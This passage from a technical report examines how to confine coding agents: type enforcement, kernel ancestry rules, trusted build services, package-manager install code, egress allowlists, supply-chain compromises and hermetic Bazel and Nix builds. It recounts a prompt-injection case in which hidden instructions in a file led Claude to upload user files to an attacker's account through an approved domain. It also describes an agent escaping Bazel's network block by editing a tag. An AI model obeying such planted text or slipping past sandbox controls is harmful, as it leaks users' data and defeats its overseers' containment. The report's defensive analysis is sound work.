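2. Its permission does not pass to other programs that the permitted reader starts.
3. A process cannot gain the permission simply by starting the permitted reader.
4. It limits what the reader can hand back.

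Type enforcement, an older technique, comes close to this. Boebert and Kain described it in a 1985 paper that Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Every running program belongs to a domain, every file has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. A missing entry means no access, so a person can check what is private in the table.

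For the flow solver, a simplified table might look like this:

| Domain | Solver code | Private models | Compiled solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read and write | No access | Read and run |
| Compiler | Read | Read | Write |

A second table controls which domains can start programs in other domains. Boebert and Kain used the two tables to ensure that every document a computer printed had security labels. User programs could start the labeling program but not the printing program, and the printing program could read only labeled data.

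SELinux builds type enforcement into the Linux kernel. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* explains it with `passwd`, the program that changes a user's password, which needs access to `/etc/shadow`, a protected file that ordinary programs cannot use. When the user's shell starts `passwd`, the new process moves into a domain that has access to the file, while the shell stays in its original domain. Roy wants almost exactly this for the compiler.

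A compiler is harder to trust with such access than `passwd`, though. `passwd` has one narrow job, and Red Hat's policy prevents its domain from starting other applications or loading unauthorized libraries. A compiler accepts many options, may load plug-ins, and turns what it reads into output. The agent can start the compiler in its privileged domain and read the output, so type enforcement alone doesn't provide Roy's third and fourth properties.

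It also takes an administrator to set up. The policy is loaded into the host computer's kernel, which all its containers share and Roy does not control. Developers who administer their own Linux machines could load a policy, but they would have to write one for their compiler and files and keep it current. Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX*, observed that type enforcement alone required significant administrative work and had not been widely adopted. SELinux has since made the mechanism much easier to obtain, but developers would still have to write and maintain the policy.

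### Rules that follow a process's ancestry

A system can track which process started which instead of putting each program in a fixed domain. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program loaded into the Linux kernel. It labels the agent's process and passes the label to every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly. It also labels files and network connections that information from a labeled source may have reached. A subagent can add restrictions for itself but cannot remove those it inherited.

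This suits rules about the order of build steps. For example, ActPlane can stop `git commit` unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source code. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular projects and found that 81% had at least one rule that depended on earlier events. Most rules also left out details needed to enforce them, such as which command runs "the test suite". ActPlane therefore lets the agent translate these instructions into precise rules, but the agent has no control over rules loaded before it starts.

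To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and generated five short work sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the rule and three broke it, either directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected the violation and got the agent to comply in 86 of the 114 sessions that broke a rule, compared with 38 for pattern matching on tool calls. The difference came mainly from the indirect violations, which happen after the harness has approved a command.

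Much of this success came from clear explanations. When ActPlane gave only a generic refusal, the number fell from 86 to 27, because the agent often didn't know how to comply. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, almost always because a rule was too broad. The benchmark probably overstates ActPlane's advantage in everyday work, because Zheng and colleagues designed it to include the indirect violations that existing tools miss.

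The tracking adds little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

But label inheritance, which makes ActPlane good at following builds, interferes with Roy's rule. A compiler started by the agent inherits the agent's label, so a rule that blocks the agent's access to the private files also blocks the compiler's, and the build fails. The rule's author could exempt the compiler, but the agent could then run the compiler itself and read its output. ActPlane also has to be loaded by a privileged process, so users in Roy's position can't use it.

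### A trusted build service

The remaining option moves the build out of the agent's reach. Roy calls it a trusted broker, and an ordinary user can set one up without changing the kernel:

1. A second user account holds the private files, outside the agent's filesystem.
2. The agent asks for a build by naming a revision of its code, and can specify nothing else.
3. The service builds that revision using a recipe the agent cannot edit.
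4. The service filters the result and returns what the agent needs to continue.

Many teams' CI/CD pipelines already resemble a trusted build service. But the build recipe often sits in the same repository as the code, where the agent can change it. To make the pipeline trusted, a person has to take over the recipe and then handle every legitimate change to the build, such as a new compiler option or code generator.

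The filter matters most, because the build's output can contain part or all of a private file. Reporting only success or failure reveals little, but the agent then has to guess what went wrong. Full error messages let the agent fix the problem but may show it the private line that caused it. A filter could return complete messages about the agent's own files and only a line number for errors in the private ones, although even an error in the agent's code may mention names defined in a private file. The finished program also contains the models' numerical constants and perhaps the names of their routines, and removing debugging information and symbols hides only the names.

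The service works best when the private files rarely change and the agent works on other code, because the agent can then still see most of its own errors. When the group is developing the private models themselves, a strict filter breaks the cycle of editing, building and fixing that made the agent useful. Roy still runs the original arrangement, accepts that compiler errors may quote private lines, and advises others with a similar setup to assume that build output can leak protected content.

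## Package managers and the need for network access

A project's developers can review the build files they wrote, but much of the code in an ordinary application comes from libraries. Package managers download these from a registry and sometimes run parts of them during installation. An agent that adds a library therefore needs a connection out of its sandbox to bring in code that nobody on the team wrote.

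### Installing the PDF library

Suppose the invoicing agent chooses WeasyPrint, an existing Python library that turns web pages into PDFs. It runs `pip install weasyprint`, and pip, Python's standard package manager, works through these steps:

| Step | What pip does | Needs the network | Runs the package's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve the version | Fetches the list of WeasyPrint releases and picks the newest one that suits the project | Yes | Sometimes |
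| Resolve indirect dependencies | Does the same for the libraries WeasyPrint needs, such as Pillow for images, and for the libraries those need | Yes | Sometimes |
| Download | Fetches the chosen files from the registry or from a mirror, a server that holds copies of its packages | Yes | No |
| Check hashes | Compares each file's fingerprint with the one the project has recorded, if it has recorded any | No | No |
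| Build | Compiles any package that comes only as source code | Usually, to fetch build tools | Yes |
| Install | Copies the files into the project's library folder | No | No |

Python packages come in two forms. A wheel is ready to copy into place and may contain compiled code. A source package may need parts of it compiled and, as *Use “pip install” safely* explains, may run arbitrary Python code from its author during the build. If pip finds no wheel that fits the machine, it downloads the source and runs the author's build code. It may have to run that code even earlier, just to determine which other libraries the package needs.

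WeasyPrint also depends on Pango, a text-layout library written in C that pip does not install. In a Linux sandbox, the agent would normally get Pango from the distribution's own servers, using a second package manager that needs administrator rights.

For the export button, the agent uses npm, the JavaScript package registry and its package manager. npm packages can include install scripts, which are commands that the package's author sets to run during installation, often to compile native code or download a prebuilt program.

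A package can also run code after it is installed. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four opportunities for a Python package to run code: one during installation, one whenever a program imports it, and two every time Python starts. The invoicing agent will import WeasyPrint in its first test, probably within minutes of installing it.

### Default settings for install-time code

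The four package managers below treat this code very differently:

| Package manager | Default | What a developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skips dependencies' install scripts and lists the packages it skipped | Approve packages, normally for one version at a time |
| pnpm, an alternative to npm | Blocks unapproved build scripts and reports the installation as failed | Allow or forbid each package by name |
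| pip | Runs build code from source packages | Accept only wheels |
| Cargo, for Rust | Compiles and runs a package's build script before compiling the rest of the package | Avoid packages that have one |

The strict defaults are recent. pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts automatically in January 2025, according to Stephane Robert's blog, and npm followed in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), which announced npm's change, says npm now also refuses libraries from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses unless the developer allows them. Git dependencies needed their own setting because they could run code during installation even with scripts switched off, as GitHub had explained in February.

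pip's *Secure installs* says that pip by default makes no checks against remote tampering and "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". As Rust's *Build Scripts* explains, Cargo runs a package's `build.rs` script as part of the build, so merely downloading a Rust package runs nothing, but an agent usually builds straight after adding a library.

When an agent installs packages, the approval lists restrict it only if a person reviews changes to them or the harness prevents the agent from making those changes. Both lists are kept in project files. npm's is in `package.json`, which an agent has to edit to add a JavaScript library, and pnpm's is in `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, according to its *Build Settings* page. npm also has a command that approves every waiting script at once, which an agent might use to fix a failed build. pnpm does not accept more sensitive settings, such as signing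 keys, from a project file, because "a cloned repository is not a trust root".

### What an allowlist of domains permits

Sandboxes usually control network access during installation with a proxy that enforces an egress allowlist. Because the traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can identify which server a program contacts but can't read what the program requests or sends.

The cloud version of Claude Code runs behind such a proxy. In July 2026, the default list in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* had 202 entries. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under restrictions, used a copy of the list with three extra entries for a model-hosting service, for a total of 205. Only 78 of the 202 entries were under headings for package managers. The others covered code hosting, container images, cloud platforms, Linux distributions, monitoring services and fonts. The invoicing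 agent needs about three of the package manager entries to install WeasyPrint and a JavaScript library, plus one or two Ubuntu servers to install Pango.

Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes the setting as of November 2026. New environments now have an "Allow package managers" box checked by default, and the list of domains it allows has grown to include Cloudflare's storage service and Google's server for Java packages. The list still includes `gist.github.com`, where anyone with an account can publish text, and every address under `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, including storage that any Amazon or Google customer can rent. The storage services are probably listed because registries keep large files in them, but the proxy cannot distinguish a registry's storage from anyone else's.

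The same list can also be too narrow. *Permission Denied* examined the reference solutions to 89 terminal tasks and found that 36 needed the network. Those 36 used 30 domains, only nine of which were on the list. The missing domains alone made just one task impossible, because an allowed server had an equivalent of what the others needed, such as the same R packages from a different registry. An agent can often find an equivalent, but it may spend a while trying blocked servers.

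For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a shorter list, a preset of 71 domains including `google.com`, for users who turn on network access. Users can also limit the agent to the three request types meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, though a read request can still leak information through its URL. The limit can also block harmless work, because Git uses a request type meant for sending data when it downloads a repository over HTTPS.

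A proxy can enforce finer rules if it decrypts the traffic. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes one that checks the host, path and type of each request. It also has an audit mode that logs the requests a policy would block but lets them through, so a team can learn what a task needs before enforcing the policy. For decryption to work, every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing one in the system's list of trusted certificates and in the separate lists that some language runtimes keep, then configuring common package managers to use it. Some tools still fail behind a proxy. Anthropic reports known problems between its own proxy and Bun, a JavaScript package manager and runtime.

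Even precise rules about requests do not account for why a request is made. *Avalon-M1* warns that a policy must fit the task as well as the host, "because registries are routes to the fix too". For example, an agent in training that has to fix a bug in a published library could download the release in which the maintainers fixed it, and the request would look like a normal installation.

Another approach limits which programs may connect to a domain. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, for an agent sandbox, lets only listed programs, including the package installers pip and uv, reach PyPI. But the list also includes the Python interpreter, which pip needs to run. Any Python script the agent writes runs in the same interpreter, so the rule blocks other tools more effectively than it blocks the agent's own code.

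### An upload through an approved domain

The file-upload problem in Claude Cowork shows that a correctly enforced allowlist can still let an attacker steal files. According to Anthropic, which learned of the problem from someone outside the company, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the request because its destination was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

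Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session's own token. It runs there because the company's servers could not have distinguished a request with the attacker's key from one sent by any other customer.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents that handles the same problem slightly differently. Its relay to the model provider adds the API key itself and by default forwards only requests for the model's output. This blocks the provider's file storage, as well as its hosted search and code execution, whose traffic would bypass the sandbox's proxy. For other allowed domains, the system still gives access to the whole service.

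These fixes work because the agent has one account with one known provider. A public registry serves downloads without a token, so a proxy has no session token to check. The proxy could instead refuse registry requests that carry a credential, but this would break installs of private packages. Anthropic's cloud sessions have a partial version of this rule. Users can store keys that a proxy adds to outgoing requests, but the proxy never adds them to requests for npm, PyPI and several other public registries. An agent therefore can't use a stored key to publish a package there, though this doesn't stop a program from using a key it already has.

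npm makes the issue concrete, because it accepts new packages at the same address from which it serves them. An allowlist entry that lets the invoicing agent install a JavaScript library also lets a program with a publishing token release one.

### Compromised packages

Attackers have exploited this combination. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about a widespread compromise of npm packages. Shan (2026) reports in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* that the compromise spread through maintainers' accounts and automation. In *npm v12’s Biggest Security Change*, the security firm JFrog describes npm malware that collected developers' publishing tokens and tried to use infected machines to compromise more packages. JFrog says the recent campaigns it reviewed all relied on npm running install scripts automatically. Robert reports that on a single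 day in June 2026, attackers published more than 286 malicious versions of 57 packages from Mastra, a JavaScript project.

In March 2026, someone released a malicious version of litellm, a library for calling language models, on Python's package registry. According to the Handbook, it added a file that ran every time Python started and sent cloud credentials to a server the attacker controlled. Blocking install-time code would not have stopped it, but an egress allowlist would have, as long as the attacker's server was not on a permitted domain. Six weeks later, a compromised version of another library, lightning, ran malicious code when a program imported it.

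Careful agents could in principle catch some of these releases. Many projects can publish evidence of where their software came from, such as a signature or a signed record of how they built it. Shan tested whether coding assistants look at such evidence before installing. The test used nine modified copies of each of six real research projects. Some had valid evidence, some had evidence signed by the wrong party, one had conflicting metadata and one had nothing added. Three models installed the software under two harnesses, one of which requested approval for each command. Shan registered the plan in advance and scored the assistants from logs of their actions, ignoring their own accounts.

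In 9 of 1,920 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened at least some of the evidence before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature, so none could have noticed the forged ones. A smaller test of more capable models had similar results. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, which cost about a dollar each. Asking for approval made no measurable difference, but a script granted every request, so the study doesn't show what a skeptical person would have done.

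The setting was somewhat artificial. The assistants installed from a local copy in a container without a network, and about two-thirds of their installation commands failed, mostly because pip could not fetch dependencies. Shan also did not test people, and few developers check signatures by hand. The result is still strong evidence against relying on agents to check on their own initiative. Shan concludes that the harness should run the check before every installation.

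### Reducing the dependence on a live registry

A lockfile with hashes ensures that later installations use the same files as the first. If someone replaces a package on the registry or a mirror, its hash no longer matches and the installation stops. But the lockfile doesn't protect the agent when it adds WeasyPrint for the first time, because a malicious release also has a valid hash. Hash checking also makes that first step more work, because pip requires a hash for every package in the installation, including indirect dependencies. The agent therefore has to resolve the whole set again instead of adding one line.

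A waiting period covers part of that gap. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that the npm registry usually removes malicious versions within hours, so pnpm by default ignores any version less than a day old. InfoQ's *pnpm 11 rc release* (2026) mentions a debate among developers about whether this would help detection. If malware were discovered only when users fell victim to it, making everyone wait would only postpone discovery, but pnpm's reasoning relies on security companies that scan new releases without waiting. The waiting period can also delay urgent fixes, since a fix for a serious flaw is itself a new release and someone has to make an exception for it. Waiting doesn't protect against malware that remains undetected, or against a package that an attacker registered long ago under a name that language models tend to invent.

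Disabling install scripts stops the method used in the npm campaigns that JFrog reviewed, but it also breaks packages that compile native code or download a program during installation. With npm, the installation finishes anyway, and the failure may appear only when the application tries to use the missing part. The agent then has to connect the error with a list of skipped packages from an earlier command. Disabling scripts also protects an agent less than it protects a server that only downloads packages, because the agent normally runs the library in its tests. A malicious library could then act with the same authority it would have had during installation.

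With an internal mirror, the allowlist needs only one package server, which the team controls and which accepts no uploads from agents, instead of several public ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes network rules that send package requests to internal mirrors or to snapshots chosen in advance. The team can hold back new releases on the mirror and remove a bad one for everybody. However, someone has to run the mirror, and if it copies everything immediately, it also copies malware. Installations that fetch extra files from elsewhere will fail unless the team mirrors those files too, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* says that some traffic still reaches outside services. For the invoicing company, a mirror with a waiting period for new releases is probably the best compromise, because the agent can still choose a library that nobody predicted.

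Vendoring goes further by copying the libraries into the project's own repository. Installation then needs no registry, and reviewers can see every changed line in a library, though few will read thousands of lines of someone else's code. The repository also grows, security fixes arrive only when someone copies them in, and compiled packages may need a separate copy for each operating system. Pango would still have to come from somewhere else.

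Teams can also confine network access to a setup phase. Codex's cloud version runs the user's setup script with full internet access and then, by default, gives the agent none. Anthropic saves a copy of the disk after setup and starts later sessions from it, so libraries can be installed before the agent begins. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* can switch policies between setup and the agent's work, and it closes every connection opened under the old policy before the agent runs its first command. Build systems such as Bazel and Nix similarly separate downloading from building for each package.

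The setup phase protects against what the agent might send, but under Codex's arrangement a malicious install script gets more network access than the agent does. The setup phase also requires the team to know in advance which libraries the agent will need. If the invoicing agent settles on WeasyPrint halfway through its work, it has to either wait for someone to add the library to the setup script or use what is already installed.

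## What hermetic builds with Bazel and Nix can and cannot seal

A setup phase separates downloading from the rest of the agent's work once per session. Bazel and Nix do this for every build step. Each step declares the files and tools it needs, and the build system fetches any outside material before running the step with access to little else. In a hermetic build, a compiler is closer to `cat` than to `cp`, because it works with the files chosen for it.

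Google released Bazel in 2015 as an open-source version of its internal build tool. Nix is a package manager with its own language for describing builds. Its package collection, Nixpkgs, is the basis of the Linux distribution NixOS.

### Hermetic, reproducible and isolated builds

A hermetic build depends only on its declared inputs, and a reproducible build yields bit-for-bit the same output each time from the same inputs. An isolated build runs inside a boundary that limits what its code can reach or damage. A build can have one of these properties without the others:

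| Build | Hermetic | Reproducible | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nix build that writes today's date into its output | Yes, for files and network | No | Yes |
| A Docker build in a fresh virtual machine that installs the newest libraries | No | No | Yes |
| A compiler running directly on a laptop, with no dates in its output | No | Yes, until someone updates the laptop's tools | No |

Nix's sandbox hides the machine's name from a build but not the time or the version of the Linux kernel. The clock is a common undeclared input. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, examined about 86,000 Nix builds that came out differently the second time and found a build date in 14.8% of them.

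Docker builds container images from a recipe called a Dockerfile, which doesn't always produce the same image, although many developers assume it does. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023, running each in a fresh virtual machine less than two years later. Only 72% still worked. They could compare the installed packages with the original ones for 1,096 images, and all the versions matched in only 70. No rebuilt image had the same hash as its original, partly because none of the projects used Docker's setting for fixing timestamps. A team that wants its agents to work in a stable container should therefore keep the finished image, because rebuilding from the Dockerfile may produce a different one.

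Of the three properties, only isolation directly limits what code can do. A hermetic build will still compile a malicious library if the library is a declared input with the correct hash. Hermeticity helps indirectly by making isolation easier. If a build step needs only its declared inputs, a team can cut off its network access and hide the rest of the disk without breaking the step.

Standards for software supply chains have also treated isolation and hermeticity separately. *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems* (Zheng, Adams and Hassan, 2024) cites a hermetic environment as a condition for the highest level of SLSA, a framework based on Google's internal practices. That was true of SLSA's early drafts, whose fourth level required builds to declare every input in advance and run without a network. Version 1.0, released in 2023, dropped that level, and its highest build level,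 the third, requires isolation but not hermeticity.

### How Bazel runs a build

Older build tools don't force developers to declare every input. In Make, a rule that omits an input usually still works, because the compiler finds the file on the disk. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) reports 15,740 Make rules with missing inputs, mostly header files that the compiler reads along with the source.

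With Bazel, developers describe in a `BUILD` file what they want to build and what each part depends on, and Bazel works out the commands. For the invoicing application, the file might declare a library containing the PDF code, which depends on WeasyPrint, and a test that depends on that library. A build then goes through these stages:

1. **Fetch.** Repository rules download outside libraries and tools. They need the network, and a well-written rule checks each download against a recorded hash.
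2. **Plan.** Bazel turns the declarations into a graph of actions, such as compiling a file or running a test, and works out which actions depend on which.
3. **Look up.** For each action, Bazel computes a key from the command, the environment variables and the contents of the inputs. If its cache has a result under that key, Bazel uses it and skips the action.
4. **Run.** Otherwise, Bazel runs the action, either in a sandbox on the same machine or on a remote server.

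The cache key has to cover everything that could affect the result, or Bazel would reuse outdated results. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) explains that Google's build system reruns a step even if only the compiler options have changed. The key also has to cover environment variables. According to *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings*, part of the consultancy VirtusLab's Bazel handbook, a pre-release of Bazel 10 sets different default variables from Bazel 9, so results cached by the older version no longer matched and the actions ran again.

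Remote execution is a strict test of whether a build step has declared all its inputs. Google's system sends only the declared inputs, including the compiler, to the machine that runs the step. A step that relies on an undeclared file fails because the remote machine doesn't have it.

Bazel's local sandbox is looser. On Linux, according to VirtusLab's *2.3.2 Sandboxing*, it makes the machine's files read-only outside the sandbox's own directory. An action can still read those files if it has their paths, and it can run the machine's own compiler.

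Sandboxed actions can also reach the network by default. Bazel introduced this default to avoid a slowdown caused by a Linux kernel bug. A later commit, *Flag if networking is allowed or denied by default*, added a setting that reverses it, and VirtusLab still recommends changing that setting by hand. At default settings, code in a local Bazel build can therefore read many of the developer's files and send data out.

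A coding agent can get around Bazel's setting that turns off network access. A target tagged `requires-network` gets network access whatever the general setting is, and tags are set in the `BUILD` files that the agent edits. The setting works well against accidental downloads, but to contain an agent, a team needs a second boundary around Bazel that the agent cannot edit.

### How hermetic Bazel builds are in practice

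Zheng and colleagues built 70 open-source Bazel projects on a Debian Linux server, recorded 150 million file operations, and checked whether each library or tool came from Bazel or from the server. Of 11,325 packages, 2,439 came from the server, and none of the 70 projects was completely hermetic. The typical project used 9 tools from the server and none that Bazel managed. Some builds also read download caches that other package managers had left on the server.

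Default settings explain much of this. Bazel's standard Python rules use whatever Python is installed on the machine, and only 1 of 13 projects had changed that. The Go rules download a fixed version of the Go tools, and only 1 of 24 projects had changed that. Developers evidently keep whichever default they get, so maintainers of build rules could make many projects more hermetic by changing the defaults.

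The study's standard was strict, because a project failed if it used the machine's copy of a basic utility such as `tar`. The study didn't test how often these packages changed a build's output. For an agent in a container, a team can prevent most of this variation by reusing the same finished image, which fixes the versions of the tools that Bazel takes from the machine. In the study, 28.6% of projects managed some of these tools through Docker or their CI configuration, but 70% of those didn't specify versions.

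### How Nix runs a build

Nix applies the same idea to complete programs and their system libraries. It first evaluates a package's description into a derivation, a file that records the inputs, the build commands and the output folder. That folder is in `/nix/store`, and its name includes a hash of all the direct and indirect inputs. Nix can therefore compute the path before it builds anything. If the result already exists there or in a trusted online cache, Nix uses it.

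Nix normally builds a package in a sandbox that contains practically nothing except the declared dependencies and has no network access, according to *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the invoicing project has a build step that produces a sample invoice. The step declares three inputs: the script `render.py`, the template `invoice.html`, and WeasyPrint. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

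1. **First build.** Nix computes the path `/nix/store/7kq2…-sample-invoice`. Nothing is there yet, so Nix runs the script and stores the PDF.
2. **No change.** Nix computes the same path, finds the PDF and has nothing to do.
3. **A changed input.** The agent corrects one word in the template. The hash changes, so the path becomes `/nix/store/c9xw…-sample-invoice` and Nix builds a new PDF. The old one stays where it was.
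4. **An undeclared input.** The agent edits the script to read a logo from `/home/dev/logos/acme.png`. The build fails with a "file not found" error, even though the logo is on the laptop, because the sandbox doesn't contain it.
5. **The repair.** The agent adds the logo to the declared inputs. Nix computes another new path, and the build succeeds.

Upgrading Pango, which WeasyPrint depends on, would also change the path, even though Pango doesn't appear in this step. Without a sandbox, step 4 would have succeeded on this laptop but failed on a colleague's. It would probably have succeeded in Bazel's local sandbox too, because the script uses the full path of a readable file.

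Builds still need source code and libraries from elsewhere, so Nix makes one exception to its network rule. A fixed-output derivation declares the hash of its result in advance, and Nix lets it use the network because a download with different contents won't match that hash. Nix fetches GitHub releases this way, for example. If the sample invoice needed a font from a website, the script couldn't download it during the build, so the agent would have to declare a separate fetch with the font's address and hash.

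The hash verifies what a fetch downloads but doesn't limit what it sends, so a team worried about leaks still needs an egress allowlist for the downloads. The fetches are at least easy to find, because the package's description lists each one with its source and hash.

With Nix, the agent also doesn't need a second package manager to install Pango, because a Nix package can list both Python and C libraries as dependencies. Monis and colleagues give the example of a Python package for satellite imagery that lists GDAL, a C and C++ library, alongside its Python dependencies.

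### Evidence from a whole distribution

Nixpkgs is the best evidence that sealed builds are feasible for ordinary software. It had about 129,000 packages when Monis and colleagues counted them, in many programming languages, and all of them have to build under Nix's rules. The collection excludes software that nobody could adapt to those rules, and more than 4,000 maintainers adapt the rest. Still, it shows that most kinds of open-source software can be compiled without a network connection once the inputs are on the machine.

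To test whether Nix builds remain reproducible over time, Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages in 2024 from 17 snapshots of Nixpkgs dating from 2017 to 2023. They compared the results with the files the project had originally published. More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot still built. Apart from one outlier snapshot in 2020, between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, and the share rose over the years.

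Reproducibility varied widely between programming languages. Over 98% of Perl packages were identical, but only about 60% of Haskell packages were. Python fell to 6% in the June 2020 snapshot because an update to pip, a tool the packages shared, had changed how it compiled Python files. The update made thousands of properly declared builds unreproducible. Python reached 98% by 2023.

Nix's 99% and Docker's 72% aren't directly comparable because the two studies tested different things. Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's source code and tools from Nixpkgs' own cache, while the Docker builds had to rely on whatever outside servers still offered. The Nix study therefore doesn't show that anyone could rebuild these packages from the original websites. Still, the cache is one of Nix's advantages, because each path identifies a package's exact inputs, which lets Nix look up the matching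 build years later.

Reproducible builds let a team check a coding agent's build without trusting the machine the agent used. A second machine builds the same commit, and if the two results are identical, nobody altered the program during the build. This doesn't help if the source code is malicious or if both machines use the same compromised compiler.

Few projects have the infrastructure to do this routinely. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which volunteers' computers sign the hashes of what they build and send the signed hashes to a central server for comparison. The system had collected more than 150,000 reports, but the paper still calls monitoring reproducibility at this scale a largely unsolved problem.

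### What adoption costs

The main cost of a hermetic build is the work of writing and maintaining the declarations. Alfadel and McIntosh (2024), in *The Classics Never Go Out of Style*, searched 35,102 active open-source projects and found 542 that had adopted Bazel. Of these, 61 had later abandoned it, after a median of 638 days. For 50 of them, the project's records gave at least one reason:

| Reason for leaving Bazel | Projects |
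|---|---|
| Poor support for a platform or another tool | 13 |
| Related projects had left | 13 |
| The language's own build tool had become good enough | 11 |
| Hard to maintain and troubleshoot | 10 |
| An obstacle for outside contributors | 7 |
| The project that needed Bazel support no longer did | 3 |
| Bazel had been an experiment | 2 |

Nearly nine in ten adopters still used Bazel at the time of the study, though some had adopted it recently and may have dropped it since. Projects written almost entirely in one language were more likely to drop it, which makes sense because one of Bazel's main attractions is building several languages together.

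Kubernetes, a large system for running containers, maintained both Bazel and Go's own build tool for four years before dropping Bazel. Ranjan, Alfadel and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems*, used this overlap to build the same 81 versions with both tools. These are the medians when each tool could run eight tasks at once, with memory given as the range across all settings:

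| | Bazel | Go Build |
|---|---|---|
| Full build | 13.0 minutes | 21.2 minutes |
| Rebuild after a change | 4.3 minutes | 9.4 minutes |
| Memory for a full build | 19.5–24.2 GiB | 5.3–5.6 GiB |
| Memory for a rebuild | 3.6–5.8 GiB | 1.8–2.4 GiB |

An agent rebuilds many times in a session, so faster rebuilds would save a lot of time. Memory use matters when a team runs many agents. Ten agents doing full builds of Kubernetes at once would need around 200–240 GiB of memory with Bazel and about 55 GiB with Go Build.

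Small projects gain less from Bazel. Ranjan and colleagues repeated the comparison on four smaller projects, and Bazel ran full builds faster in only one and used more memory in all four. *Does Using Bazel Help Speed Up Continuous Integration Builds?* (Zheng, Adams and Hassan, 2024) tested caching on the last 100 commits of 70 projects. Caching made long builds 4.2 to 4.7 times as fast and medium ones about 1.2 times as fast, but did little for short ones.

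None of these studies isolates the effect of hermeticity on speed and memory use, because Bazel's detailed build graph also affects both. Bazel would probably not be worth the effort for the invoicing company, because its application is small and lockfiles with hashes plus a fixed container image would provide much of the same protection with less work. A company with a large codebase in several languages and long builds might want Bazel even without agents.

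### Agents that write the declarations

If the main obstacle is writing declarations, coding agents could remove it. Monis and colleagues tested this with Vibenix, an agent that writes Nix packages. After a user provides a project's address, Vibenix chooses a template, has a language model complete it and tries to build the package. When the build fails, the model uses the error to make a change and tries again.

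With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, Vibenix produced a package that built in 95.3% of 466 cases, at an average cost of $0.14. An existing tool that gives the same model a single attempt reached 5.6%. Almost all the difference therefore came from feeding errors back to the model. Packaging suits agents well because a strict sandbox turns a forgotten input into a visible failure that the agent can act on.

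However, many packages that built didn't work. In a manual check of 100, only 47% worked correctly. Some programs look for another program at a fixed location such as `/usr/bin/git`, which doesn't exist under Nix, and the error appears only when someone runs them. Monis and colleagues added a stage in which the model tries out the package in a virtual machine and revises it. This raised the share that worked to 82% and more than doubled the cost, to $0.33 per package. The automated tests didn't detect the improvement at all, so a team relying on a successful build and a few standard checks would have had little idea which packages worked.

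Vibenix also handled maintenance, where many Bazel projects had trouble. It updated 87.6% of 267 existing packages to new versions that built, although the same doubts apply about whether they all worked.

A team could get better or worse results than these. The test packages were relatively easy, because a human had already packaged each one successfully and Monis and colleagues had excluded any that needed changes to their source code. Vibenix usually fails on projects whose build scripts download files, and it can't package a project if Nixpkgs lacks a library the project needs. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably succeed more often. The study didn't test the harder and more common job of converting a company's private codebase, with its unusual scripts and undocumented tools.

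When an agent can edit a build's declared inputs, the declarations restrict it only if a person or a policy decides which changes to accept, as with the approval lists of npm and pnpm. These changes are easier to review than most, because a new download appears as a few lines with a name, a source and a hash. A team could let the agent freely declare files from the project and packages from an approved snapshot of Nixpkgs, and require approval only for a new outside source.

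As with a lockfile, a reviewer can't tell from the hash whether the first download is safe. Vibenix doesn't have the hash of a new download in advance, so, like human packagers, it enters a placeholder, lets the build fail and copies the correct value from the error message.

### What stays outside the build

If the agent chooses a new library halfway through the work and no copy is available locally, the library has to be fetched, and someone has to decide whether to allow the download. Hermetic builds make the download a brief, separate step, so the agent doesn't need network access before or after it, but they don't make the choice of library less risky.

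The agent also does much of its work outside the build. Nix's sandbox prevents a package's build script from reading the developer's SSH keys, but it doesn't restrict commands the agent runs in its own shell. The PDF library will also run outside the build sandbox when the agent starts the application to test the export button. Hermetic builds therefore complement a container or virtual machine around the agent but can't replace it.

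Tests against live services can't be hermetic. If a test calls the company's real storage bucket, its result depends on what is in the bucket that day, which nobody can declare as a hashed input. Bazel could cache a successful result and keep reporting it after the bucket's permissions had changed. A test that starts its own database from declared files can be hermetic, but it tests a copy of the database instead of the live one.

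Bazel and Nix cannot seal deployment. They can skip a build step they have already done because the step only produces files. When Terraform changes the permissions on a storage bucket, the purpose is to change the cloud account itself, which requires a network connection and a working credential. A hermetic build can guarantee exactly which version of the application the company deploys, but the authority to deploy it has to come from outside the build.

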